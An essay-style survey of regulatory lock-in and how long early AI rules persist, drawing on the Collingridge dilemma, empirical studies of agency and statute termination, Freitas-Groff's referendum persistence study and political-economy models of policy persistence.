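# Regulatory lock-in and the persistence of early AI rules

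## The timing problem and what it means to undo a rule

Regulatory lock-in is a state in which a rule, an agency or a technical standard stays in place because it is too hard to change, even when people would not choose it again. Scholars of technology have long worried about lock-in, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made the problem more urgent. State lawmakers in the United States introduced nearly 700 pieces of AI legislation in 2024, the year in which the European Union adopted its AI Act, a broad law on the development and use of AI systems. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, warns that such texts may quickly lose their relevance. People who want governments to wait tend to fear that a rule written with too little knowledge will remain after the reasons for it are gone, while those who want governments to act now fear that firms and habits will form around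 the technology and make it hard to change before anyone knows enough to write a good rule.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, set out the standard version of this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful social effects to justify doing so. Once they do know, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of the argument, which contains Collingridge's answer to it.

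Control becomes slow because a mature technology is entrenched. Other technologies, investments and routines have grown up around it, so changing it means changing many of them too. Entrenchment can also hide the mistake. Collingridge's example was energy planning. Planners assume generous growth in demand and build large central power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which seems to confirm the forecast. Since the planners count only a shortage as an error, efficiency measures and small-scale supply look riskier, and the forecast is never really tested. Collingridge called this the hedging circle.

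Following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by exposing errors, Collingridge took mistakes to be unavoidable. Rather than seek better forecasts, he asked which decisions leave people best placed to find and correct their mistakes, and he called such decisions corrigible. The control cost of a decision is the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. A decision is insensitive to error if people can discover and remedy the mistake quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly. Where nobody can estimate the control cost beforehand, Collingridge advised options with low fixed costs, since a failure then wastes less money. He also advised keeping several options open. This flexibility has drawbacks. For example, many small units are easier to redirect than a few huge ones, but they give up economies of scale.

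Collingridge's cases were system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. The warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. These are features of machines and buildings, but a rule, which is also a decision taken in ignorance, can share them. A duty to label synthetic images needs little infrastructure, and a government can drop it at small expense. A licensing regime with its own agency, a review process lasting years and factories designed to pass that review looks much more like an irrigation scheme. Governments may adopt either kind of rule early, and although the dilemma is about timing, Collingridge's answer mostly concerns what kind of decision to take.

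He also rejected the view that a decision is rational only if its makers can fully justify it beforehand. That standard would rule out almost any early regulation or deployment of a new technology.

The answer has weaknesses. Genus and Stirling point out that small, correctable steps are poorly suited to problems that call for urgent and sweeping change, such as climate change. A government that thought AI posed a danger of that kind would have some reason to accept a high control cost. Collingridge also did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could win influence against incumbents, the firms already established in a market when a government makes a rule. The dilemma is also sharper for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later examination of the dilemma in practice, considers what people know separately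 from what they can control. It lists technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined among the more difficult and contentious cases. General-purpose AI fits that description well.

### Three senses of undoing a rule

If the aim is to make decisions that people can correct, much depends on what correcting a rule means. It may mean repeal, which removes the text. It may mean restoration, which brings back the earlier state of affairs, or the parts of it that people miss, without imposing a burden they can't bear. Or it may mean cancellation, which would erase the rule's consequences, as if it had never existed.

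No act can be fully undone, because time runs one way. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is therefore in a sense irreversible. If a government builds a highway in May, it can tear up the road later, but nobody will have used the land for anything else that May. A couple who divorce easily will still have been married. Whether an act counts as reversible depends largely on how it is described, and an act described narrowly enough, as exactly what it was when it happened, is irreversible by definition.

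Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, contrast the view that every change is irreversible with the view that people could in principle undo the effects of any change, given enough time, energy and resources. Neither view helps anyone choose between policies, so they treat reversibility as relational. A change is more or less reversible for a particular party, with that party's resources and over a span of time that matters to it. For example, soil that would recover over geological time is still lost to the village that farms it.

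Reversibility therefore comes in degrees. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) names the variables that determine the degree: how long the effects last, how much it costs to revoke them, and how well something else can replace what was lost. Most disagreements over regulation are probably about substitution. Pols and Romijn illustrate it with a broken pair of escargot tongs. A new pair does the same job, so the loss is trivial unless it matters that they are the same tongs, in which case it is permanent.

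A licensing rule might drive a small AI company out of business. Repealing the rule would not bring the company back, though another might serve the same customers within a year. Repeal would then have restored some competition to the market, but not the original company, with its staff and line of research. Judging how reversible a rule is therefore requires first deciding which features of the earlier state should return.

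Repealing a rule ends further spending on compliance but seldom recovers what firms have already spent. Economists call such unrecoverable spending a sunk cost, and Sunstein notes that environmental rules create sunk costs when they require firms to change their technology. Pols and Romijn add that one setback can make later ones harder to reverse, because it leaves the party with less to recover with. Their concern is poor communities, but a start-up that has spent its reserves on compliance is in a similar position, while a large incumbent usually is not. Restoration can also fail when only part of what was lost comes back. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if whatever people can do falls short.

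The word "irreversible" deserves some suspicion. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes its thermodynamic, medical and economic senses and asks whether each only describes or also evaluates. In environmental science the word often does both. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 articles that made substantive use of either concept and found that about three quarters gave no explicit definition. Of another 319 articles that used the terms only in passing, more than a third contained a warning.

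A permanent loss does not always call for special precaution, as with Sunstein's example of a lost wisdom tooth. Buhr and colleagues reproduce a better definition of irreversibility from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which a change is irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer. A similar definition would work for law. A statute that takes eight years to amend may be reversible for a country but irreversible for a company with eighteen months of funding.

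### What persists when a rule persists

Parts of a rule, or of the body that administers it, can end while others continue. In *Public policy termination*, an early study of how governments end policies and why they rarely do, Peter deLeon distinguished ending a governmental function from ending an organisation. A study of lock-in benefits from distinguishing an organisation, its function, the wording of a rule, and the rule's effect. A legislature can close an agency and hand its duties to a ministry, which ends the organisation but not the function. An agency can also outlive its original task by taking on another.

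A rule's effect can change even when its wording does not. The US federal minimum wage is not indexed to inflation, so its value falls as prices rise. Political scientists call this drift. It needs no vote, so opponents who cannot repeal a policy may get much of what they want by blocking every update.

Changes in technology can make a rule ineffective in the same way. Suppose a law places duties on developers whose models take more than a fixed amount of computation to train, a limit known as a compute threshold. If engineers learn to build equally capable models with half the computation, the models that worried the drafters may fall below the threshold. The law would then bind almost none of the developers its drafters had in mind, even though its wording hadn't changed. Drift can also extend a law to far more people than anyone intended, if computation becomes so cheap that ordinary firms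 cross the threshold.

China's early rules on generated content are a milder case. In November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued provisions on "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters content such as text, images and sound. The provisions required providers to disclose and label synthetic material. Neuillé argues that the spread of chatbots soon made them inadequate and even made their vocabulary outdated. In May 2023 the agency adopted new measures on "generative AI", which took effect that August. These measures still refer providers to the deep synthesis provisions for the labelling of generated images and video, so Neuillé goes too far in calling the earlier effort obsolete. The agency and its function continued, and the old wording remained in force but covered a smaller share of the problem.

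Drafters can also change a rule's wording to preserve its effect. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised its official definition of an AI system in November 2023 to keep it relevant. Anyone counting only texts that survived unchanged would score that revision as a failure. A count of laws in force includes laws that nobody enforces, and a count of closed agencies includes some whose work continues elsewhere. Survival figures therefore mean little unless readers know which of the four things has survived.

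### A mistaken rule or a mistaken delay

A rule is locked in when people would choose differently if they were starting again, but the difficulty of changing it holds them back. A rule may also last because people still want it, and then its age is no reason to object to it. Path dependence is the broader idea that later outcomes depend on early choices, because each step makes some later steps easier and others harder. A path-dependent process may end in lock-in, but it may also lead to an outcome that nobody regrets.

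Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Sunstein gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that is not yet profitable to mine. Owning the land lets the investor mine later if extraction becomes cheaper, and the investor may reasonably pay for that option even if the mine never opens. Both sides of the timing dispute can appeal to this idea, because waiting preserves the chance to write a better-informed rule, while acting may preserve the chance to control a technology before it becomes entrenched. Sunstein finds the same conflict in climate policy, where emissions build up in the atmosphere if governments wait and capital is committed irreversibly if they act. He concludes that such problems usually involve irreversible effects on more than one side.

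A legislature can repeal a mistaken early rule, but nobody will refund the compliance costs, and the rule may leave behind an agency with its own reasons to carry on. A mistaken delay leaves nothing to repeal. To correct it, a government has to pass the missing rule after other people have built their plans around the technology, and it can't undo any harm that occurred in the meantime. Neither mistake can be cancelled, and only the early rule can be repealed, so which is harder to correct depends on restoration: how much of what each mistake destroyed people could get back, how soon, and at whose expense.

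## How often laws, agencies and rules are undone

Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to measure how often governments remove what they have put in place. Most of this work covers the United States, and the results vary widely. In one well-known count, about 15% of federal agencies disappeared over fifty years, while in another, covering a similar span, about 60% did. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers drew their samples and what they counted as an ending.

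The hazard rate is a better measure than the percentage undone, because the percentage depends on how long the researchers watched. The hazard rate is the chance that something still in existence ends in the next period, usually a year. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, about 40% of a group of agencies would end within fifty years, and at 4%, nearly 90% would.

### Agencies

Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist, made the first serious count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He compared a list of the organisations inside a set of US executive departments in 1923 with a list for 1973. Of the 175 organisations on the first list, 148 were still there fifty years later. The other 27, about 15%, had gone, which is a hazard rate of roughly a third of 1% a year.

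Some later works misreport this result. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, writes that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, which would be 6%. The 421 appears to be the sum of the 175 organisations of 1923 and the 246 that Kaufman found only on the 1973 list. Those 246 still existed in 1973, so they could not have counted as endings and don't belong in the denominator. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, give the correct 15%. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, a review of studies of organisational survival, gives 27%, perhaps by mistaking the number of endings for a percentage.

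Even 15% is too low as an estimate for agencies in general, because of survivor bias. Two snapshots fifty years apart miss any agency that Congress created in, say, 1930 and closed in 1945. The 1923 list also left out every agency that had already failed, so it favored agencies that lasted. Kaufman conceded that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

The New Deal shows how much the snapshots missed. Boin and his co-authors traced 63 federal organisations created between 1933 and 1936, during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. More than half lasted no longer than twelve years, so they were both created and closed between Kaufman's two dates. Only 16 were still operating in 2007. Most of the losses came in the first twenty years. The survivors were very durable, and about a third of the 63 lasted at least half a century. These were unusual organisations, which Roosevelt's government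 set up hastily in an economic emergency. The eight relief bodies among them lasted eight years on average. But a government that regulates a new technology in a hurry may also produce unusual organisations, so the case may still be relevant.

Lewis designed his own study to avoid survivor bias. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official handbook of the federal government, to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. Of these 426 agencies, he reports that 62% had ended by the close of 1997 and 38% still existed, which would imply about 264 endings. But his printed count is 251, or 59%, and *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, also gives 59%. His statistical tables use 423 agencies and 251 endings. The article doesn't resolve the discrepancy, but about six in ten agencies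 had ended on any of these figures.

Statisticians call the agencies still open at the end of 1997 right-censored, because nobody could know how long they would go on. Treating them as permanent would overstate how long agencies last, and dropping them would understate it. Lewis used survival analysis, which counts the years each agency is known to have lasted without assuming when the open ones will close. Lewis's 62% is not a lifetime figure, since an agency that opened in 1995, for example, had had only two years in which to fail.

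Censoring also complicates annual rates. Glor divides the 62% by the 51 years of the study and gets about 1.2% a year, which would be a fair average only if all the agencies had existed from the start. Lewis's tables record 251 endings over 6,477 agency-years (one agency existing for one calendar year), a hazard rate of nearly 4% a year. This is more than ten times the rate implied by Kaufman's figures. Part of the difference is survivor bias and part is age, because all of Lewis's agencies were young when he began to follow them, while many of Kaufman's were already old.

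How often agencies end also depends a good deal on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. The US Bureau of Mines lost its personnel and most of its functions in 1995. The National Biological Service also ended as an independent agency, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it set up the Surface Transportation Board to take over the commission's remaining duties. The bureau and the commission both date from before 1946, so they fall outside Lewis's count, but he uses them as examples of agencies that ended. He also says that the federal government rarely gives up an authority once it has it.

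Peters and Hogwood (1988) recorded changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. By Glor's account, 14% of the 2,245 changes were terminations and 49% were successions, in which one organisation replaced another. Replacement was about three and a half times as common as closure. These shares of recorded changes do not directly measure the chance that a given agency would close, but they suggest that a headline rate of endings mostly measures reorganisation.

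The same problem makes it hard to compare countries. Glor's review lists 22 endings among 140 German federal agencies between 1949 and 2006, and 228 among 336 Irish agencies between 1922 and 2009. The Irish researchers counted mergers, splits and transfers to local government as endings. The German researchers counted an ending only if an agency vanished from a directory or changed its name and location at once. German agencies may well be more durable, but we can't tell from these two numbers how much more. In the same review, 11% of 3,339 US trade associations ended if only disbanding counts, and 33% if mergers, transformations and associations lost from the records also count.

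### When agencies end, and why it may not be a correction

Political scientists long assumed that agencies become safer as they age. Anthony Downs argued in the 1960s that an agency builds ties to the groups it serves, so its risk of being abolished should be highest at the start and fall from then on. Theories of deliberate agency design imply the reverse. If politicians build an agency to withstand their opponents, it should be safest when new, while its founders are still in power, and more exposed as their coalition breaks up.

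Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the hazard rate of closure rose, peaked about five years after an agency's creation, and then fell. They argue that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is competent and loyal. News about agencies is rare and usually bad, closing one is expensive, and it is almost impossible to recreate the same agency afterwards. Politicians therefore wait until there is enough evidence of failure to justify the cost, and they have found no strong reason to close most of the agencies that survive this period. The model also predicts fewer closures when budgets are tight, because closing an agency costs money at first. In the data, agencies were less likely to be closed when the deficit was high, although politicians nearly always present closures as a way to save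 money.

The curve could fall even if no single agency became safer as it aged. If some agencies are fragile from the beginning and others are sturdy, the fragile ones will be abolished early, and the average hazard rate will drop as the sturdy ones make up more of those that remain. An agency that has lasted twenty years is likely to last longer, but its age may not be the reason.

Some evidence suggests that agencies often close because political control changes, so a high closure rate does not necessarily mean that governments find and remove their mistakes, as Collingridge wanted. Lewis found that an agency's hazard rate was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. An agency was about 20% less likely to last ten years if one party had created it while controlling both Congress and the White House and the other party later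 controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

James, Petrovsky, Moseley and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion about Britain in *The Politics of Agency Death*. They tracked the UK government's executive agencies, which carry out public services at some distance from ministers, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up, especially when those agencies were in the news. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed than those that met them. Parties also close organisations they created themselves. In the United States, Democratic presidents and Congresses closed 83% of the New Deal organisations that had ended by 2007, all of which Democrats had created.

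### Programmes and statutes

An agency usually runs several programmes, and Congress can end one of them while the agency continues. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed 2,059 US federal domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. They separated elimination from restructuring, transfers of authority and changes in spending, distinctions that are often unclear in studies of agencies. Elimination and restructuring were both common. The risk also depended on how much the party make-up of Congress had changed since the programme began, much as it did for the agencies Lewis studied. Corder (2004) followed 216 federal credit programmes from 1974 and found that 56% had ended after about 25 years.

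However, evidence from spending programmes may not apply to regulation. A grant programme needs money every year, so opponents have regular chances to cut its funding without repealing it. A rule that forbids something or requires a licence puts most of its cost on people outside government, so it can stay in force with a small staff and no new vote.

Evidence on statutes is more directly relevant. In *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2020) studied congressional repeals from the period after the Civil War onward and found that repeal is most likely within ten years of a law's passage. This roughly matches the early peak for agencies. In those early years, opponents of the original decision are often still active, and fewer people have made plans based on it.

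The Inflation Reduction Act, a US law of August 2022, subsidised clean energy and let the government negotiate some drug prices. No Republican voted for it, and in the 2024 election the party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. In July 2025 Republicans passed a law that ended the tax credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. They kept support for nuclear power and battery storage, and left drug price negotiation in place. The timing fits the pattern that Ragusa and Birkhead describe, but the repeal was only partial. A dataset that records only whether a statute survives would miss most of what happened, whether it counted the act as repealed or surviving.

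Counts of repeals are also limited because they include laws that Congress removed as obsolete and omit laws that lost their effect through drift. The ten-year finding is therefore better evidence of when opponents succeed than of how many laws stop working.

### Rules that agencies revise

Much regulation consists of agency rules that fill in the detail of general laws, and agencies can change these rules without a new act of the legislature. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West, McGarity and colleagues (2017) examined 183 parent rules, the original regulations to which later amendments attach, from three US agencies. The agencies had revised 73% of them at least once and made 462 revisions in total, an average of about 2.5 per rule, or about 3.5 per revised rule.

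This suggests that agencies do return to their rules after writing them. The agencies made many of these changes without any formal requirement to review old rules, often because the regulated groups pressed for the changes. That offers some reassurance to anyone who worries that the first version of a rule will be technically wrong, at least where an agency has the power to change it.

The figures show less about whether anyone can get rid of a rule. A revision may rewrite the central obligation or make the rule stricter, or it may only extend a deadline or correct a reference. Censoring is a problem here too, because a rule that nobody had revised by the end of the study may have been recent. Frequent revision may even help a rule last, because each change can remove a complaint that might otherwise have grown into a campaign for repeal.

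### What a narrow vote changes a century later

The studies so far measure how long laws, agencies and rules last, but not how much difference the original decision made. Suppose 80% of a group of laws are still in force after a century, but 75% of comparable proposals that failed at the same time have also become law by then. Passing the first group would then have made little lasting difference. The relevant quantity is counterfactual persistence, which is how much more likely a policy is to be in force at a later date because it passed at an earlier one.

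The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how often policies persist in *Persistence in Policy* (2023), using U.S. state referendums. He collected more than 800 policies voted on since 1900 whose results were within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. He then traced whether each policy, or a version of it, was in force in later decades.

The method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, relies on close votes. It compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. If one measure won 50.5% of the vote and another won 49.5%, their electorates were almost equally divided, and bad weather or another contest on the same ballot might have tipped either result. On average, the main difference between the two groups is that the narrow winners took effect, so the narrow losers show roughly what would have happened to the winners if they had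 failed. Comparing every measure that passed with every measure that failed would be misleading, because the ones that passed were on average more popular, and popular policies tend to stay in force anyway.

The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the threshold. It would fail if campaigners could arrange to finish just above the threshold, which is difficult in a statewide secret ballot.

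Let W(t) be the share of narrow winners in force t years after the vote, and L(t) the share of narrow losers that some later decision has brought into force by then. Counterfactual persistence after t years is the difference:

P(t) = W(t) − L(t)

Once the winners of a vote take effect, close to 100% of the proposals that narrowly won are in force and close to none of those that narrowly lost, so the difference is nearly 100 percentage points. Freitas-Groff found that after a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, against just under 40% of the narrow losers, a difference of about 40 points. The result of a vote decided by a few thousand ballots a century ago still strongly predicts what the law is today.

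The gap had shrunk by about 60 points. Only about 20 of those came from repeals, and the other 40 came from proposals that had narrowly lost but later became policy, mostly within the first few years or decades. After a few decades, proposals that had still not become policy seldom did, and policies still in place were seldom removed.

The outcome of a close vote tends to last, whether the policy passes or fails. About eight in ten narrow winners stayed in force, and people who fear early regulation usually point to this result, which does support them. But about six in ten narrow losers were still not in force a century later, although half the voters had wanted them. Rejecting a policy therefore usually led to its lasting absence, not just a delay in which the state kept its options open.

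After a century, policies that had narrowly failed had changed status about twice as often as policies that had narrowly passed. This doesn't show that mistaken inaction is easier to correct than mistaken action, because nobody classified the original decisions as mistakes. General growth of government over the twentieth century would also push late adoptions up and repeals down, whatever the merits of each policy. And the figures record only final status, so a state that adopted a safety rule after forty years counts as having changed course, even though its residents went without the rule until then.

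Freitas-Groff checked whether the effect came from trivial measures that nobody revisited. Neither his own ratings of each policy's importance nor official forecasts of its fiscal effect made a difference. Removing policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because states often repeal such policies. The effect was similar across subjects and political leanings, but weaker for measures that affected many people directly, drew heavy news coverage before the vote, or had broad support. For proposals with more than 55% support, he estimates that persistence after a century is about a quarter smaller, since such proposals are more likely to pass eventually anyway.

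Supporters of a losing measure sometimes try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same kind of design to local votes on land conservation. Places where a referendum barely failed went on to hold, on average, about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed. That is enough to explain why some losers catch up, but it is fewer repeat attempts than one might expect from campaigners who lost by only a point or two. Trying again should be relatively easy in land conservation, because a town can always ask its voters for money to protect another piece of land, while a proposal to ban or license something usually has to come back as much the same question.

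Freitas-Groff's main estimate of 40 points is the effect of narrowly passing an existing proposal whose supporters may try again if it fails. Using a method that removes the influence of later attempts, he puts the lasting effect of a successful campaign at about 60 points. This relies on the strong assumption that passing has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one.

The hundred-year figure comes from votes held before about 1923, none of which concerned a technology changing as fast as AI is now. The study also covers only policies that reached a ballot and divided voters, so it provides little evidence about proposals that never reached one. Freitas-Groff also looked at Congress, state legislatures and referendums in other countries, and found broadly similar persistence, though with smaller samples and shorter periods. The main difference was that bills that failed in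 Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes followed a similar pattern. Defeats seem less final when lawmakers can bargain over the size of a measure than when they face a yes-or-no vote.

### Which parts last

The high closure rate for agencies is compatible with the long life of referendum results because the two measure different things. Lewis counts the Interstate Commerce Commission as an agency that ended, even though the Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining duties. Freitas-Groff asked whether a policy or a version of it was still in force, and by that test the duties that moved to the new board survived. Similarly, when Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in 1996, US energy secretary Hazel O'Leary said in testimony quoted by Carpenter and Lewis that "the overwhelming majority" of its programmes would continue after abolition. O'Leary had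 an interest in defending the department, but the Peters and Hogwood figures suggest that programmes usually do continue after an agency is abolished.

The agencies in the study by Wagner and colleagues changed the wording of most of their rules, some of them many times, but a rule can be revised repeatedly and keep its basic requirement. Organisations and wording change fairly quickly, while functions and basic policy choices tend to stay. The evidence that functions and policy choices persist is thinner, since it rests heavily on one study of referendums and on counts of reorganisations. Their persistence also matters more for lock-in, because a firm that objects to a licensing requirement gains little when a different office starts to issue the licences.

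Kaufman's old agencies may have lasted because the public still wanted what they did, which would not be lock-in. Freitas-Groff's comparison of measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed is stronger evidence of lock-in. Voters were equally divided on both groups at the start, so initial support cannot explain why the measures that passed were twice as likely to be in force a century later. People may have grown attached to whatever policy they had, though he found no sign that passing a measure made voters like it more.

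The studies also roughly agree on timing. The risk to an agency peaks at about five years, a statute is most likely to be repealed in its first ten, and most proposals that narrowly lose and later succeed do so within a few decades. If a government sets up an agency to license a new technology and closes it eight years later, it will probably have handed the licensing to another body. Dropping the licence requirement takes a separate decision, which becomes much less likely if nobody has made it in the first decade or so.

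## Why policies stay in place

A licensing requirement stays in place until someone with the power to drop it does so. Scholars have proposed several reasons why this seldom happens. Most of these reasons would apply about equally to the absence of a rule, which matters to anyone choosing between regulating early and waiting.

### Vetoes and the narrow choice in a repeal

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking where someone can block a proposal. A bill in the US Congress has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. An existing policy stays in place by default, so blocking a change at any one of these stages is enough to keep it.

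*Undoing Past Policies*, an essay by Ragusa based on the book with Birkhead, reports that single-party control of every stage of lawmaking only weakly predicts repeals. Majorities repealed more when they had few internal factions and had just won Congress after a long time out of power. The Republicans who took over in 1995 met both conditions, and over the next few years they ended the main cash welfare programme, the national speed limit and the Glass-Steagall restrictions on banks. Lawmakers can also bypass a veto point. In 2025 Republicans cut the clean-energy tax credits through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. That procedure is meant for taxes and spending, so repealing a licensing duty would normally take sixty votes.

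If vetoes were the main cause of persistence, policy should change least where the parties are evenly matched and often have to share power. Robinson and Tazhitdinova (2025) studied US state taxes from 1910 to 2022 and found that swing states changed them as often, and by about as much, as states dominated by one party. This finding may not extend to bans, which are harder than taxes to adjust by degrees.

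Ragusa and Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over sixty years into new laws, amendments, reauthorisations, appropriations and repeals. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber or become law, even after allowing for other features of the bills. Veto points also block new laws, so they can't explain this difference. Some repeals were probably gestures that their sponsors never expected to pass, but Ragusa also has an explanation that applies to serious attempts.

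The sponsors of a new law can win enough votes by softening a clause or promising to support someone else's bill. A repeal leaves much less to bargain over. If lawmakers repeal a statute without replacing it, the policy from before the statute applies again. The policy that applies if lawmakers fail to agree on anything new is called the reversion point, and in a repeal everyone knows it in advance. A legislator who dislikes a licensing law but dislikes having no rules even more will vote to keep the law. If the repeal fails, a law without an end date continues.

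A law that is hard to repeal can still be weakened by amendment. In 2017, Republicans controlled Congress and the White House but failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law they had campaigned against for years. They did cut the penalty for having no insurance to zero, so the requirement to have insurance remained in law but was no longer enforced.

### Groups and money already spent

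The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that policies can create their own defenders, because people who benefit from a new programme organise to protect it. A later government that wants to cut the programme must impose visible losses on them in return for small savings for everyone else. Pierson's comparison of Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's governments also suggests that newer programmes are easier to cut. In 1986 Thatcher's government cut Britain's earnings-related state pension, which was eight years old and had few pensioners to defend it. Reagan's 1981 plan to reduce early-retirement benefits under Social Security, a programme more than forty years old, collapsed within days.

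The clean-energy credits are a more recent test. In 2024, eighteen House Republicans wrote to the Speaker asking him not to end the credits prematurely. Companies in their districts were receiving the money, and Ragusa gave this as one reason why a wholesale repeal would be difficult. There was no wholesale repeal, but the letter did not prevent the cuts of 2025. Three years may be too short for the beneficiaries of a policy to become strong enough to protect it.

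Coate and Morris object in *Policy Persistence* (a 1995 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999) that the explanation based on organised groups is seriously incomplete. If farmers are organised well enough to defend a subsidy, they were presumably organised well enough to win it in the first place, so they would have it today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it. Anyone who blames the earlier decision has to explain how it changed people's incentives.

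Their own explanation is that people spend money to take advantage of a policy and are then willing to pay more to keep it. The model has two periods, one firm, and a politician who accepts political contributions. The firm works in sector A or sector B, and each move between them costs it *s*. It earns π<sub>A</sub> in sector A. In sector B it earns π<sub>B</sub>(1) if a policy favouring that sector is in force and π<sub>B</sub>(0) if not. Moving to B is worth the cost when the policy is in force, and moving to A is worth the cost when it isn't. The policy costs the public *C*, which is more than it adds to the firm's profits in B.

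The second period comes first in the reasoning, because the firm looks ahead to it. A firm that is still in sector A would have to move to benefit from the policy, so the most it would pay for the policy is:

π<sub>B</sub>(1) − *s* − π<sub>A</sub>

A firm already in sector B has paid for its move and would have to pay for another if the policy ended. It would pay up to:

π<sub>B</sub>(1) + *s* − π<sub>A</sub>

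Being in sector B therefore raises the firm's willingness to pay by 2*s*. It also lowers the smallest contribution the politician will accept. The politician values both social wealth and personal income, and will give up γ units of social wealth for one unit of income, so this minimum is the social loss from the policy divided by γ. That loss is smaller when ending the policy would mean paying for another move.

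Suppose the firm earns 10 in sector A, and in sector B earns 14 with the policy and 4 without it. Each move between sectors costs 2, the policy costs the public 12, and γ is 2. A firm in A would pay at most 14 − 2 − 10 = 2 for the policy. The policy would reduce total wealth from 10 to 14 − 2 − 12 = 0, so the politician wants 10 ÷ 2 = 5, and there is no deal. A firm already in B would move to A if the policy ended, leaving it with 10 − 2 = 8, so it would pay up to 14 − 8 = 6 to keep the policy. Total wealth would be 14 − 12 = 2 with the policy and 8 without it, so the politician wants only 6 ÷ 2 = 3, and the policy stays.

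In the first period, a firm that starts in A compares its earnings over both periods. If the policy is in force, a firm that moves to B earns 14 in each period, minus 2 for the move and 3 for the later contribution, for a total of 23. Staying in A earns it 20, so it moves. Without the policy, moving would earn it only 13, so it stays in A and never finds the policy worth paying for. The policy is therefore in force in the second period only if someone introduced it in the first, even though it makes society poorer in both.

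Coate and Morris identify several cases in which this result fails. Past policy has no influence if moving costs nothing. It also has none if the politician cares only about social wealth, because the policy then never passes, or only about personal income, because it then always passes. An organised public could outbid the firm. If many firms benefit, each may leave the others to pay for the lobbying, and the policy may lapse.

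The model also implies that a politician may refuse to introduce a policy that would benefit everyone for one period but do harm afterwards, if they expect it to persist. The prospect of lock-in can therefore deprive society of a useful temporary measure.

Coate and Morris's model was meant for subsidies and rules that raise profits, such as price controls. It fits compliance spending less well. A company that has already bought equipment to meet a testing rule would gain less from repeal than it would have gained from blocking the rule in the first place, so it opposes the rule less. But it has a reason to defend the rule only if the equipment earns it something while the rule lasts, for example because the rule keeps out rivals that have not bought the equipment.

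### Uncertainty about who would gain

A policy can survive without any lobbying or investment if voters don't know how a change would affect them. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed that voters may reject a reform that most of them would support once it was in place.

Imagine 100 firms voting on a reform. Forty know that they will gain 5 each. Of the other sixty, twenty will gain 5 and forty will lose 4, but none of them knows which group it is in. Each of the sixty therefore expects a change of:

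(20 × 5 − 40 × 4) ÷ 60 = −1

All sixty vote no, and the reform fails, even though the total gain would have been 140 and sixty firms would have wanted to keep the reform after seeing its results. No firm in the example is irrational or especially afraid of risk, and all of them know the totals. The sure winners could offer to compensate the losers, but the offer is hard to believe because a majority would have a reason to stop paying after the reform.

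Fernandez and Rodrik were trying to explain the politics of trade. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened their economies against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policy. It had been hard to tell before the change which companies would do well.

The sixty firms vote for the status quo whether the reform removes a rule or adds one. They vote to keep their licences when the proposal is to abolish an old licensing system. They also vote against a duty to test AI models before release, even if most of them would come to value the trust that testing brought.

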